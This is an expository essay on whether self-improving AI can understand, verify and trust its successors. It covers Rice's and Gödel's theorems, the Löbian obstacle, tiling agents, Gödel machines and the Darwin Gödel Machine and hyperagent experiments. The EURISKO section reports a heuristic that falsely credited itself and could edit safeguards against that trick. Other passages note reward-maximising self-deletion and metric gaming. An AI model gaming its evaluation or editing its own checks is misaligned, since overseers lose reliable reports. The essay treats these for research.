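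The filter had to do all its work twice to make its predictions. The physicist Lloyd (2013) argues in *A Turing test for free will* that some extra work of this kind is unavoidable. He numbers all the programs that answer yes or no and gives them a time limit *T*, counting silence as "no". If *f*(*d*, *k*) is the answer of program *d* to question *k*, then *f*(*k*, *k*) is the answer program *k* gives when the question is its own number. Lloyd defines *g*(*k*) as the opposite of *f*(*k*, *k*).

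If a program could compute *f* within the time limit, another program could compute *g* within the limit too. This second program would have its own number, which we can also call *g*. Given its own number as input, program *g* outputs *f*(*g*, *g*) by the definition of *f*, but it also outputs the opposite of *f*(*g*, *g*) by the definition of *g*. This is a contradiction, so no program can compute *f* within the limit, and any general method of predicting these programs must sometimes take longer than the programs themselves.

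Lloyd concludes that simulating yourself is less efficient than simply being yourself, but the theorem shows only that this is sometimes true. It rules out a shortcut that works for every program, though many programs have shortcuts of their own. For example, anyone who reads a program that counts to a billion and then prints "yes" knows the answer immediately, without waiting for it to run.

Predictions can also be useful without being perfect. Lloyd notes that algorithms can be improved to fail less and less often. He recalls studying the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant for a long time, convinced that he might choose anything, and then always ordering the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife knew he would.

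A seed AI mostly needs predictions about its successor, such as whether a new way of searching memory will be faster or whether a new training rule will lead to fewer errors. The successor doesn't read these predictions and try to falsify them, so the trick with Contrary has little bearing on them. The AI can also predict an average without predicting any single output, much as an engineer can know how a sorting program's running time grows with the length of the list without sorting anything.

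### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide which will happen for every possible program and input. The proof resembles the one about Contrary. If such a decider existed, we could write a program that ran the decider on its own code and then did the opposite of the decider's answer, so the answer would be wrong.

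Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem applies to any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No general method can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

For example, suppose we had a perfect test for whether a program sorts lists correctly. For any program *A*, we could write a program *B* that first runs *A*, ignores the result, and then sorts its list by a method known to be correct. *B* sorts correctly if *A* stops, but never gets to the list if *A* runs forever. Testing *B* would therefore show whether *A* stops, and Turing proved that no method can do that for every *A*.

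By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given nontrivial property of behavior. This seems to be an obstacle to redesign, because being more intelligent than one's predecessor is such a property. Yampolskiy raises the theorem against one kind of self-improver, which would search all possible programs for a better version of itself. He concedes that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem.

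Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but nobody needs one to redesign a system. A program that starts at 100 and repeatedly subtracts 1 until it reaches zero will obviously stop. But suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. To know whether it will ever stop, we'd have to settle Goldbach's conjecture, which says that no such number exists. Engineers who want to know how their software behaves write programs like the countdown rather than the search.

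A designer can also use a test that approves a change only when it can confirm that the change is good, and rejects all others. Rice's theorem allows such a test. A seed AI using it would miss some improvements but could still make many.

This reply works less well for neural networks, because training sets their weights without regard to how easy they are to analyse. The obstacle there is the amount of work, though, rather than undecidability. A network that scores an email does a fixed amount of arithmetic and stops, so in principle someone could find out everything about its behaviour by trying every email. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>400</sup> possible emails of 100 words, which is too many to test, and a sample may miss the ones that matter. A good explanation of the network might reduce the work.

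### Gödel's theorem, Lucas and Penrose

The best-known argument of this kind comes from mathematics. In 1931 Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules of proof that a machine could check. For any such system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, he constructed a statement *G* that amounts to "*F* cannot prove this statement". If *F* proved *G*, it could also prove that *G* is provable in *F*, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, it can't prove *G*, which means *G* is true. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

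The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that these results show no machine is equivalent to a human mind. On his account, any machine's mathematical reasoning amounts to some formal system *F*. The machine can't prove the statement *G* for that system, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that *G* is true. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If they are right, Yudkowsky's argument from equality with the builders fails at its first step, because people could never build an AI with their own level of general intelligence. A machine also couldn't establish some truths about its own reasoning that its builders could see.

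The standard reply is that people can see less than Lucas supposed. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can prove this conditional statement itself. To assert *G* outright, a person has to know that *F* is consistent. Most mathematicians are confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. But a formal system that captured all the mathematics a person could ever accept would be enormously complicated, and we have no way of seeing that it is consistent.

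A mind may well not be consistent. The logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from axioms that he found convincing, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 with a contradiction that followed from them. People make mistakes, hold contradictory beliefs and correct themselves, and a machine could do the same.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley made a related point using a sentence which states that Lucas cannot consistently assert it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself. It doesn't follow that they have a power of insight that he lacks.

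Penrose also proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects, perhaps involving gravity, that computers don't reproduce. Lloyd counts this among the more extreme arguments that computers can't think, and cites the physicist Max Tegmark's finding that the brain's surroundings suppress any large-scale quantum effects.

A limit remains on one narrow kind of explanation. A consistent reasoner can't use only its own methods to prove that those methods are consistent (Löb's theorem gives a related limit for machines that require a proof before changing themselves). The limit applies to mathematicians too, but it hasn't stopped them from discovering new methods of proof.

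### Yampolskiy's other limits

Yampolskiy collects many further objections to recursive self-improvement, which vary a good deal in strength. One is a short proof that it is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a certain problem. If the program could modify itself and then solve the problem, it would have been able to solve it all along, since the modification would be part of the solution. This contradicts the assumption, so no such modification is possible.

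The proof depends on confusing what a mind can do now with what it can learn to do. Someone who doesn't know algebra can't solve an equation today but may be able to after a course. The proof's reasoning implies that the course couldn't have taught them anything. It would also rule out all learning by machines, but machines do learn.

A more careful objection relies on algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given text. Yampolskiy reports a proof by Matt Mahoney that a self-improving program gains very little complexity. If each version produces the next without any outside information, we can describe version *n* by giving the first version and the number *n*. The number takes only about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits, so a million rounds of improvement add about 20 bits.

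This result is about complexity, which isn't the same as ability. A very short program could play perfect chess by examining every possible continuation, but it would need an absurd amount of time. A much longer program that plays well in a few seconds may be far more useful. A page of random letters has high complexity and no use. The proof also assumes a closed system, but an AI that reads books, runs experiments or gets test results takes in new information.

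Physics also sets limits, because any computer has finite matter, energy and speed. Yampolskiy accepts that present machines are probably very far from these limits. Some tasks also leave no room for improvement, such as checkers, where researchers have already worked out perfect play. Neither kind of limit would prevent a system from redesigning itself many times before reaching it.

I find Yampolskiy's objections about testing the most serious. A new version of a system may be better at chess and worse at poker, and then someone has to decide whether it is an improvement. If the aim is general intelligence, the system needs a test for levels of intelligence above its own, which he calls an unsolved problem. Nothing inside the system can check its highest-level parts. Small errors that don't affect performance at first could also build up over many versions, until the system misjudges its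 successors or stops working altogether.

An evaluator can sometimes judge abilities greater than its own. A weak chess player can find out which of two strong programs is better by having them play each other, and checking a proof is usually much easier than discovering one. Scientific judgement and long-term planning have no such test. But these objections about evaluation have little to do with a mind's inability to contain itself, since they would be just as serious if people did all the redesigning.

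### What the limits leave open

A seed AI could work within most of these limits. It can have the description of its own design that it needs without keeping a live record of every bit in its memory. Its forecasts about a successor only have to be right often enough to guide the work, and no theorem rules that out. Its tests have to approve some good changes and very few bad ones, but they can be inconclusive for most possible programs.

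Bostrom's later stage depends most on understanding in the sense of explanation, which is also the sense the theorems have least to do with. Apart from restricting proofs of one's own consistency, they don't limit explanation, because none of them addresses how hard it is to find out why a mechanism works. For the same reason, they don't show that an AI could do it. That depends on how orderly the mechanism is and how good the AI is at this kind of research. For a system whose abilities lie in billions of trained weights, the mechanism could be disorderly and the AI could be bad at the research.

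## Requiring proof before every change, and the problem of trusting a successor

A system that rewrites itself could damage the part it needs to notice the damage. One proposed safeguard is to let it make a change only after proving that the change is an improvement. This creates a problem when the successor will also act on proofs, because the system must then prove that its successor's proofs can be trusted.

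### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the best-known design for such a system. A Gödel machine starts with two programs that run side by side. The problem solver deals with the outside world and may be quite bad at it. The proof searcher looks for ways to rewrite the machine's software, including the proof searcher itself.

One of Schmidhuber's examples is a robot that needs at least a litre of petrol an hour and has to find hidden fuel depots in territory it only partly knows. It earns reward in proportion to how long it keeps going, up to 100 years. While the problem solver drives the robot around, the rest of the machine works like this:

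1. **Axioms.** The programmers give the machine a formal description of its hardware, its initial code, its rewards and costs, and whatever they know about its surroundings. They add the ordinary rules of arithmetic and probability and a utility function, which defines the machine's goal. The robot's utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. The code can contain a description of itself for the same reason that a program can print itself.
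2. **Search.** The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites. They can extend a proof only by valid steps, such as adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so they can't produce an invalid one.
3. **Target theorem.** The searcher is looking for a proof that starting a particular rewrite at time *t* has higher utility than continuing to search: *u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(keep searching at *t*).
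4. **Switch.** When it finds such a proof, the machine checks that *t* hasn't already passed, waits until then, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite may replace all of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function.

The target theorem compares the rewrite with everything the searcher might find later. Suppose the robot finds a route planner that would add a year to its life, but with another hour of searching it would find one that adds ten years. If installing the first planner meant losing the second, the target theorem would be false, and a machine with true axioms couldn't prove it. The robot could still install the first planner if its new software would go on to find the second.

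Schmidhuber calls each switch globally optimal in the sense that the machine never accepts a small improvement if doing so would make it miss a larger one that it would otherwise have found. But the switch is optimal only relative to the machine's utility function, axioms and proof searcher. The machine would ignore a far better rewrite if it couldn't prove the rewrite was better.

Schmidhuber's theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but they also have to be true. If they included the false statement that a particular depot never runs out, the robot could validly prove that it should delete its code for finding other depots. It would then stop when the depot ran out.

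### Why no full implementation exists

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, partly because someone has to write the axioms. This is easy for a game with fixed rules, but much harder for a robot in unknown territory or a language model that has to answer whatever people ask. Schmidhuber notes that the axioms can describe a range of possible environments and use probabilities. The machine then has to compare expected rewards across that whole range for the rest of its lifetime, which makes the target theorem harder to prove.

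The search is also very slow. It gives each small program a share of the time that shrinks as the program gets longer. Schmidhuber proves that this is optimal up to a constant factor, but the constant can be enormous. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets a share of about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>. A computer that performs a trillion steps a second would take about three years to run each step of that program.

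The machine could in principle rewrite its searcher to reduce this constant, but the original slow searcher would have to find the first such rewrite. Schmidhuber ends by asking which useful theorems programmers should add as axioms so that the machine doesn't have to prove them. Better automated theorem provers would also help with the search, but they wouldn't supply true axioms about the world.

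*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a proof that a program which examines and modifies itself can be equivalent to a Gödel machine and share its guarantee of optimality. That doesn't make the target theorem any easier to prove. (The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more recent system, keeps the name but tests its changes instead of proving them.)

### Löb's theorem

The other difficulty would remain even with perfect axioms and unlimited computing power. It comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a proof system that includes basic arithmetic, and let *φ* be any statement:

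> If *T* proves "if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true", then *T* proves *φ*.

The statement in quotation marks expresses *T*'s trust in itself about *φ*. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that, by Löb's theorem, a proof system can trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. It therefore can't have this trust about statements it hasn't settled, although we might expect a good proof system to.

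The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves that if *φ* is provable in *T*, then *φ* is true. Adding "*φ* is false" to *T* as an axiom gives a larger system that can prove that *T* doesn't prove *φ*. If *T* doesn't prove *φ*, adding "*φ* is false" can't cause a contradiction, so the larger system has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which can happen only if *T* already proves *φ*.

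### Why an agent can't approve its equal

Suppose an agent takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. It can't list everything the successor will do, because the point of building a successor is to have it work out things the agent hasn't. So it tries to prove a general claim:

1. The successor will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
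2. If *T* proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore, every action the successor takes will be safe.

The agent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line is the problem because, by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove it for a particular action only if *T* already proves that the action is safe.

*T* can prove that some actions are unsafe, such as pouring petrol on a fire. For such an action, the second line implies that *T* doesn't also prove it safe. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so the agent would have shown that *T* is consistent, which Gödel's theorem forbids if *T* really is consistent. The agent therefore can't approve its successor by this argument, although the successor's rule is exactly as good as its own, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

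An agent that requires proof that a change is safe before making it can't approve a successor that follows the same rule. People sometimes confuse this obstacle with the familiar fact that some safe changes have no proof of safety. In the online discussion *Here’s a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, one participant proposes requiring a safety proof for every change and accepts losing the safe changes that have none. Another replies that work on the obstacle starts from this proposal.

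The same problem affects the Gödel machine. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But a faster searcher will carry out its later rewrites sooner, which is good only if those rewrites are good. To prove that they will be, the machine needs a reason to trust its own future proofs. Schmidhuber can assume from outside that the axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove it.

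### A chain of three successors

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ordinary arithmetic plus some facts about the world, and let *T*<sub>1</sub> be *T*<sub>0</sub> with an added axiom that whatever *T*<sub>0</sub> proves is true. An agent that reasons in *T*<sub>1</sub> can approve a successor that reasons in *T*<sub>0</sub>, because the added axiom implies that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since the axiom applies only to what *T*<sub>0</sub> proves and not to everything *T*<sub>1</sub> proves.

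We can build *T*<sub>2</sub> by adding trust in *T*<sub>1</sub>, and *T*<sub>3</sub> by adding trust in *T*<sub>2</sub>. If the original agent starts with *T*<sub>3</sub>, the chain goes like this:

| Agent | Its proof system | Systems it can prove consistent | Strongest successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *T*<sub>3</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub>, *T*<sub>2</sub> | One that uses *T*<sub>2</sub> |
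| First successor | *T*<sub>2</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub>, *T*<sub>1</sub> | One that uses *T*<sub>1</sub> |
| Second successor | *T*<sub>1</sub> | *T*<sub>0</sub> | One that uses *T*<sub>0</sub> |
| Third successor | *T*<sub>0</sub> | None of these | None of these |

Each agent gives up one layer of trust when it builds the next. The third successor can still do arithmetic and may be excellent at everyday work, but it can't approve another successor that uses any of these systems.

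Starting with a million layers would allow a million rewrites, which might be enough in practice. Most engineering doesn't need proofs about the consistency of strong proof systems, so the lost layers might not matter until they ran out. But a seed AI is supposed to produce successors that reason better than it does, and this method makes each one weaker in at least one respect.

### Tiling agents

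Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, looked for agents that could approve successors very similar to themselves, with similar goals. They called these agents "tiling" because the design repeats like tiles on a floor. *Seeking Collaborators* describes tiling as a test, which a design fails if an agent built to it would choose to turn itself into something that no longer matches the design.

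Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the obstacle. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), their paper gives two constructions of an endless series of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

One way to get such a series is to use an unspecified whole number, *κ*. Under the proof system's weakened axiom of self-trust, if the system proves something about *κ*, and *κ* is greater than zero, then it is true of *κ* − 1. Each agent acts only if it can prove that the next *κ* steps will be safe.

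Suppose that *κ* is 100. The original agent builds a successor in step 1. The successor takes step 2 after proving that steps 2 to 101 will be safe. The weakened axiom lets the original agent rely on this proof only up to step 100, but if it can also show that step 1 is safe, it has the 100 safe steps it needs. The successor uses the same proof system, so the chain of successors can continue without the proof system getting weaker.

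Each guarantee covers only a finite number of steps. That number can be as large as we like, but no agent in the chain can use this argument to prove that everything will stay safe forever. The method is also better suited to avoiding harm than to achieving a goal that has no set deadline.

Goals of that second kind show why unlimited trust would be dangerous. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. If it could be certain that tomorrow's agent would press the button, it could leave it alone today. Every later agent could reason the same way, and then no agent would ever press it.

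Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded their methods as only a partial answer. They left open how a self-modifying agent should make decisions when it has probabilities instead of proofs.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* suggests the simpler restriction of letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then decides whether to act on each conclusion, so it doesn't have to approve all of the second agent's actions in advance. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. But a seed AI restricted this way could never improve the protected code, even if that code became the main limit on its progress.

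Another possibility is to change the logic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Löb's theorem then follows from three principles:

- The agent accepts whatever follows from two things it accepts.
- If it accepts something, it also accepts that it accepts it.
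- It accepts everything that its logic can prove.

A logic that also assumes everything the agent knows is true runs directly into Löb's theorem. The paper proposes two logics that avoid this problem and still plausibly model human knowledge and belief. But a logic that allows such sentences can't keep all three principles in full, so its agents will sometimes fail to draw seemingly obvious conclusions about themselves.

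### Successors smarter than their designers

The tiling problem is already hard when the successor is as intelligent as the agent that builds it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes this case from a harder one, in which the successor is more intelligent and must still be trustworthy.

You can't predict every move of a chess program that is much better than you. If you could, you would be just as good, because you could play those moves yourself. You can still be confident that the program will win, because you know that it is good at chess and is trying to win.

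In their January 2015 report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares asked how an agent could reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors can't write realistic characters much smarter than themselves. An agent in this position can't check each of its successor's actions, so it has to rely on general facts about the successor, such as its goal and its rule for choosing actions.

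This kind of reasoning leads to the Löbian obstacle. An agent could avoid the obstacle by checking every possible action itself, but that would waste the successor's extra intelligence. Fallenstein and Soares had already shown that certain agents that rely on proof can approve similar successors if they can prove some basic facts about their environment. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that this works in an environment described by a causal graph (a diagram of which events influence which others) with a specific structure. But an agent in an unfamiliar environment may be unable to prove even those basic facts.

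### Logical induction and probabilistic trust

An agent could trust its successor with high probability instead of requiring proof. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. But ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that doesn't know them all needs a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved or disproved.

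Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a method for this in 2016, called logical induction. It works like a market in which the price of each statement is its probability. A statement priced at 70 cents pays a dollar if it turns out to be true. The method sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can keep making money without risking large losses.

Such a reasoner comes to trust the beliefs of its later, better-informed self, even without knowing what it will conclude. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 90%, it now gives that statement a probability of about 90% or more. If it didn't, a trader could buy the statement whenever the later price was likely to be higher, then sell at a profit.

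The guarantee holds only in the long run. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) points out that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also applies to the same method running for longer, not to a redesigned successor with a different method. And it covers beliefs but not choices, so an agent still needs a rule for deciding what to do.

Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it wouldn't prefer to modify that self when given the chance. Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses, all at once, a plan for every situation it might face. They assume that the agent's reward depends only on what it does, not on how it thinks. The agent then gains nothing from modifying itself, since it could have planned the same behaviour from the start. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has planned everything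 doesn't have to trust anyone.

In a later theorem, the agent decides about one situation at a time and doesn't know what it will choose in the others. It still has no reason to modify itself, but this depends on strong assumptions. The theorem assumes that each modification can fix only one other choice. It also assumes that the agent values its other choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew the best option. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

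They describe their theorems as sketches and hope to make them more realistic. The theorems also concern stability more than improvement. Their agent always picks the action that it expects to be best, and the theorems don't account for how long this choice takes. A real system with limited time could benefit a great deal from a better algorithm, which is the kind of change a seed AI would try to make.

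### Evidence instead of proof

Many people doubt that a self-improving system needs any of this. Engineers build bridges and update programs without proving that they will never fail. They use theory where they have it, test what they build, leave a margin for error, and fix problems as they appear. An AI could do the same and run more tests than any human team.

Defenders of proof reply that an AI might rewrite itself many more times than engineers rebuild a bridge, so even a very small chance of error could add up. If each rewrite independently has a probability *ε* of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of getting through *n* rewrites without one is (1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>:

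| Chance of a serious flaw per rewrite | No flaw after 100 rewrites | No flaw after 1,000 | No flaw after 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

Keeping the total risk below 1% over a billion rewrites would require an error rate of about 1 in 100 billion per rewrite. Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low for a whole AI system, because it would take far too many tests.

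The calculation assumes that the system can't repair its mistakes. If a rewrite makes the system worse at arithmetic, it or its programmers may notice and restore the old version. The argument is much stronger for flaws that damage the system's goals or its ability to detect flaws. A system damaged in that way might approve further bad changes instead of restoring the old version.

A system could also lower the error rate it accepts with each change, by requiring stronger evidence, so that the total risk never exceeds a fixed limit. For example, it could allow a risk of 1% divided by *n*(*n* + 1) for rewrite number *n*. That is 0.5% for the first rewrite, about 0.17% for the second, and about 1 in 100 million for the thousandth. These risks never add up to more than 1%, however many rewrites the system makes.

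This takes less evidence than it sounds, because for many statistical tests the amount needed grows only with the logarithm of the certainty required. The thousandth change would then need about three and a half times as much evidence as the first, if both offered the same improvement. An improvement half as large typically takes four times as many tests to confirm.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, used this idea to replace Schmidhuber's requirement of a proof with a statistical certificate for each change. Their system spreads a limited amount of risk over the whole series of changes and separates the search for changes from the tests that confirm them. Without precautions like these, a system that tried 1,000 useless changes, each with a 1% chance of passing by luck, would accept about ten of them.

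Wu and colleagues tested the method in numerical and synthetic experiments. They measured wrongly accepted changes, the improvements the system kept, and the work needed for checking. Stricter tests let through fewer bad changes but reject more good ones or take more work. The experiments help in studying this trade-off, but they don't show how well the method would protect a large AI system that was redesigning itself.

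A certificate also covers only the test that produced it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) examines whether a system will still do well on new cases after it has modified itself. The wider the range of models the system's changes could produce, the easier it is to find one that fits the test cases by luck and does badly elsewhere.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) treats self-improvement as a series of proposed changes that must pass a gate, which could require either a proof or a good test score. It shows that without a limit on the programs involved, no gate can guarantee both reliability and progress in every case. Such guarantees become possible if each evaluation has a fixed limit and the system chooses from a finite number of proposals. Real computers do have limits, so this result is more a reason to restrict self-improvement carefully than to give up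 on it. The paper also shows that a system's real performance can fall while the system keeps satisfying an imperfect measure, even if its goals never change.

This last problem affects proof as much as testing, because a proof also depends on a measure of success that somebody has to choose. Proof can rule out mistakes in reasoning, provided that the hardware works, but not mistakes in the utility function the programmers wrote. Schmidhuber gives the example of a task in which the machine earns the most reward by repeating one simple action as fast as possible. A Gödel machine with that task might prove that it should delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher.

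## The case that improvement needs selection, not self-understanding

A Gödel machine has to prove that a change is good before making it. A much less demanding method is to produce many variants of a system, test them and keep the ones that do well. Nobody, including the system itself, has to know why a variant works. Evolution produced the human brain this way, so selection can produce intelligence given enough time. A seed AI has less time, and it would have to find good changes among a huge number of useless ones.

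### EURISKO

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early system of this kind. His first program, the Automated Mathematician (AM), searched for interesting mathematical concepts by making small changes to short Lisp programs, guided by a set of heuristics. In its successor, EURISKO, the heuristics could also change other heuristics. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) notes that these included the heuristics used to judge what was worth pursuing.

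EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science fiction war game in which players design a fleet on a fixed budget. Its fleets won the American championship in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat regularly went through the program's results and steered it towards the promising ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

EURISKO rated heuristics by the discoveries they had helped to make. One heuristic it invented soon had almost the highest rating possible, and Lenat didn't understand why until he watched it run. Whenever the program made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers, although it had contributed nothing. Heuristics could edit the program's code, including any safeguard against this trick, so Lenat finally set aside a small part of the program that heuristics couldn't edit.

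EURISKO eventually ran out of useful changes. Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, thought its improvements to itself hadn't opened up enough further improvements. Lenat and John Seely Brown's later analysis of AM suggests another likely reason. *Beyond Fixed Representations* recounts that much of AM's apparent creativity came from storing concepts as short Lisp programs, because a random change to one often produced another meaningful mathematical object. Random changes are much less productive in a field without such a convenient notation, or in a large program where most of them break something.

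### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models made the method more practical because they can propose changes that are likely to work. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used one to improve a coding agent, which is a language model with a scaffold for reading, editing and running code. They dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof, since they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system repeats four steps:

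1. **Archive.** The archive starts with a single agent that can run commands and edit files. It later holds every working agent that the system has produced.
2. **Parent choice.** The system picks a parent at random from the archive. It favours agents that score well and have few children, but every agent has some chance.
3. **Self-edit.** A fixed prompt presents the parent's code and a record of its work on a test problem, and asks for one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement to a copy of its own code.
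4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 coding problems, then more if it does well. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

The language model's weights never change. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in published software, up from 20.0% for the starting agent. Both agents used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages where OpenAI's o3-mini solved the problems, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes to the agent included better editing tools and ways of handling long texts.

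Zhang and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. In one version, the starting agent made all the changes, so later agents couldn't use their improvements to produce better successors. In another there was no archive, and each agent simply modified the one before it. Both versions did worse than the full system. The first result suggests that some agents had become better at improving agents, which is a small case of what Yudkowsky calls strong self-improvement. The second suggests that a mediocre agent is sometimes worth keeping because a later change makes it useful. (AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, also generates and tests programs, but it mostly works on programs other than its own.)

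*Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a successor to this system, instead guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole family of descendants, or clade, will be. The search can therefore favor an agent with a modest score over one with a high score and poor descendants. The method beat earlier self-improving coding agents on SWE-bench and Polyglot while using fewer hours of computing.

### Hyperagents

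The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the fact that editing its own code is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent edit itself. The prompt used to request improvements is also fixed, so the system can't learn to request better ones.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026, revised November 2026) made this part editable. A hyperagent combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which rewrites agents. Both belong to the same program, so the meta agent can also rewrite itself. The meta agent initially gets only the locations of the code and earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code.

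The archive remains, with a similar rule for choosing parents. Suppose an agent has score *α* and *n* working children, and the three best agents have an average score of *m*. The chance of choosing that agent is proportional to

> 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−10(*α* − *m*)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

Suppose three agents score 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 and have four, zero and one children, respectively. Their chances of being picked next are about 19%, 64% and 17%, so the system would usually try the second agent, which has no children, instead of returning to the highest scorer.

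In one experiment, the hyperagents worked on two jobs at once. The first was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The second was writing a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's movements so that it can learn from practice. During the search the robot had to walk forward, but in the final test it had to raise its body as high as possible, which is best done by jumping. These are the median final scores from five runs of 100 rounds:

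| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Original Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with prompts rewritten by hand for each job | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 overstates the improvement in judgement. Zhang and colleagues point out that the starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format. Judging by figures in one hyperagent's notes, about half the papers in its sample were accepted, so random guessing would score about 0.5 and the gain over guessing is closer to 0.2.

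The fixed meta agent did badly partly because its instruction was bare. In most runs it didn't even correct the format. When people wrote suitable prompts for the older system, it did almost as well as the hyperagents, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The hyperagents had found a replacement for those human-written prompts. On Polyglot, where the older system already had suitable prompts, the hyperagents rose from 8.4% to 26.7% but had no advantage over it.

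Some of the meta agents also gave themselves useful tools, such as a record of scores across generations and a memory for conclusions and plans. In one entry, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced, and proposed combining them.

To test whether such habits help with other work, Zhang and colleagues moved the evolved hyperagents to grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They kept the meta agents fixed and gave each 50 rounds to produce a better grader. The median gain was 0.0 for both the original meta agent and agents from the older system with rewritten prompts, compared with 0.630 for the evolved hyperagents. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, compared with 0.100 for only the task agent. This is good evidence that the hyperagents had learned something general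 about improving programs, though part of the gain again came from learning to produce answers in the right format.

The advantage was mostly speed. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and new ones 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. If improvements to the improver led to ever larger gains, the head start should have grown. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement, which they regard as a long-term motivation for the work.

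### Choosing changes by reading them

Testing every variant is slow, and a worse variant can score higher by luck. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, September 2026) supplements testing with a language model that reads the complete code of two agents and predicts which is better. Each comparison costs about 4 cents, and a new agent needs at most ten, while testing an agent on 50 Polyglot problems costs about $6.

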